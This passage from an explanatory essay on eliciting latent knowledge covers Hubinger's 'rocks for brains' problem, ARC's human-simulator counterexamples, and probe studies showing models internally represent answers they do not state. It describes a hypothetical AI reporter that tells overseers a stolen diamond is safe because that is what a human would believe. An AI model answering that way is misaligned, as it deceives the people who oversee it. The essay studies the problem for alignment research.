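Hubinger tried to fix this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of just those in the training data. But people don't understand every question, so the requirement has to exclude the ones they couldn't answer. If the model describes people who understand nothing, every question is excluded and the two outputs never have to agree. Hubinger named this problem "rocks for brains". He considered it essentially fatal to the revised method, just as the problem with the training data was to the original.

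The model could also save bits by predicting that people would avoid complicated situations. If it predicts that nobody would choose to live for a million years, it doesn't need to describe what people would say after living that long.

Some of these problems may have solutions. For example, the method could require agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone could define "basic" without referring to people. Hubinger assumes that a model fits its training answers perfectly and that a preference for short descriptions decides between the candidates, so we can't infer from his analysis what ordinary training would do.

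### The human simulator

Christiano later described a case in which copying people is simpler even if the model has no ready-made description of them. This case became the central problem of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

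The reporter could work in two ways. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal picture of the room. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as the answer. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

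Text can mislead just as a camera can. A person who read only the two published trials of the useless drug would conclude that it works. A human simulator would give the same answer, even if the predictor had inferred that another 38 trials had failed.

Penalizing complexity is the obvious remedy, but it may work only when the predictor is fairly small. A human simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. With a small predictor, the translator may well be shorter. But as the predictor gets larger and its concepts less like ours, the definitions can get longer without any obvious limit, while the human view of the world stays the same length, so beyond some point the penalty favors the human simulator.

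Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor keeps track of individual cells. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A human simulator must contain the people's rules about objects. A direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each type of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. If the objects are large enough, the translator is longer than all of the rules.

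Christiano and colleagues also considered using the reporter to compress the predictor. A direct translator works only if the predictor stores facts in particular places, so knowing the translator reveals a lot about the predictor. A human simulator needs only the forecast video, so it reveals much less. But a predictor based on simple laws, like those of the Game of Life, is already short, so a long translator may not shorten it enough to make up for its own length.

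They doubted that including a model of people in the predictor would help the direct translator, which bears on Christiano's earlier proposal. A human simulator describes how people answer questions as completely as a direct translator does, so it shortens the description of people by the same amount. Since the simulator is also simpler, any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor.

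In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 winners and a counterexample to each family of proposals. Some entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would believe. ARC replied that the best possible compression might use a human simulator to work out which worlds a person would consider likely, group those worlds by their answers to the questions, and encode only the group. That encoding is shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. It also copies their errors.

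Other entrants wanted to penalize any reporter that would help predict human behavior. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator with its workings scrambled, which would be useless for any other task but might still be simpler than a direct translator.

These counterexamples show what could go wrong, but not what usually does. ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor represented the world, so it rejected any method with a single plausible failure. It wasn't sure that anyone could compute the ideal compression in practice, and expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The counterexamples therefore show that preferring short descriptions doesn't guarantee honest answers, but not that it always makes them less likely. A direct translator may be shorter than a system that imitates people when a model's concepts are close to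 ours.

### When the stated answer is worse than the represented one

Some experiments suggest that current models represent correct answers even when they give popular wrong ones. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also assign a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. A predictor that had learned how often people make this mistake would behave this way, but so would one that simply associated Washington with its largest city.

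Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the difference on a range of tests. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity just before the model answered, and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's own. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA, with four options per question.

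| Model | Model's answer correct (%) | Probe correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 85.8 |

On most tests of ordinary knowledge, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did no better than the models. Qwen 2.5 7B got 78.8% of social science questions right, for example, and its probe got 79.0%. We would expect this if models represent the truth about misconceptions but repeat what people say, because the common answer to an ordinary question is usually the right one.

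However, the probes may have learned the test's shortcuts instead. Turner estimated that someone could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, which is close to the score of several of these probes. That estimate applies to the original test, whereas Park and colleagues sampled four options per question. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A probe trained on correct TruthfulQA answers can learn to favor answers that open this way, while the model has had no comparable training.

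A similar problem may affect another of the large gaps, on a test of social bias where "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe could get much of that improvement by learning how often "undetermined" is right.

Park and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity so that the part that determines the answer matched the probe's choice. This raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 56.7% to 73.5%, so the model can use the information once it is connected to the output. But the change would transfer the probe's choice just as readily if that choice relied on a shortcut, such as the wording of the options, instead of the facts. Having the model write its own answers is a better test, because it has no options to compare. In that test, a version of the change raised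 Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

This kind of gap can also look larger than it is. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier using Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activity separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The 98.2% measures how well the classifier ranks cases, while the 45.1% depends on the model's threshold for flagging a hazard. A model could rank every case correctly and still miss most hazards if that threshold were too high.

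*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found something like this on a logic task, where models judged whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions well (0.887, where 1 is perfect) without any probe. So the correct verdict was reflected in the model's scores, but the model didn't reliably answer with the right word. Adjusting the threshold between "yes" and "no" may be enough to fix such errors.

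Other facts are harder to elicit. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Training that rewards truthful answers can reinforce only the answers a model produces, so it might never reinforce these.
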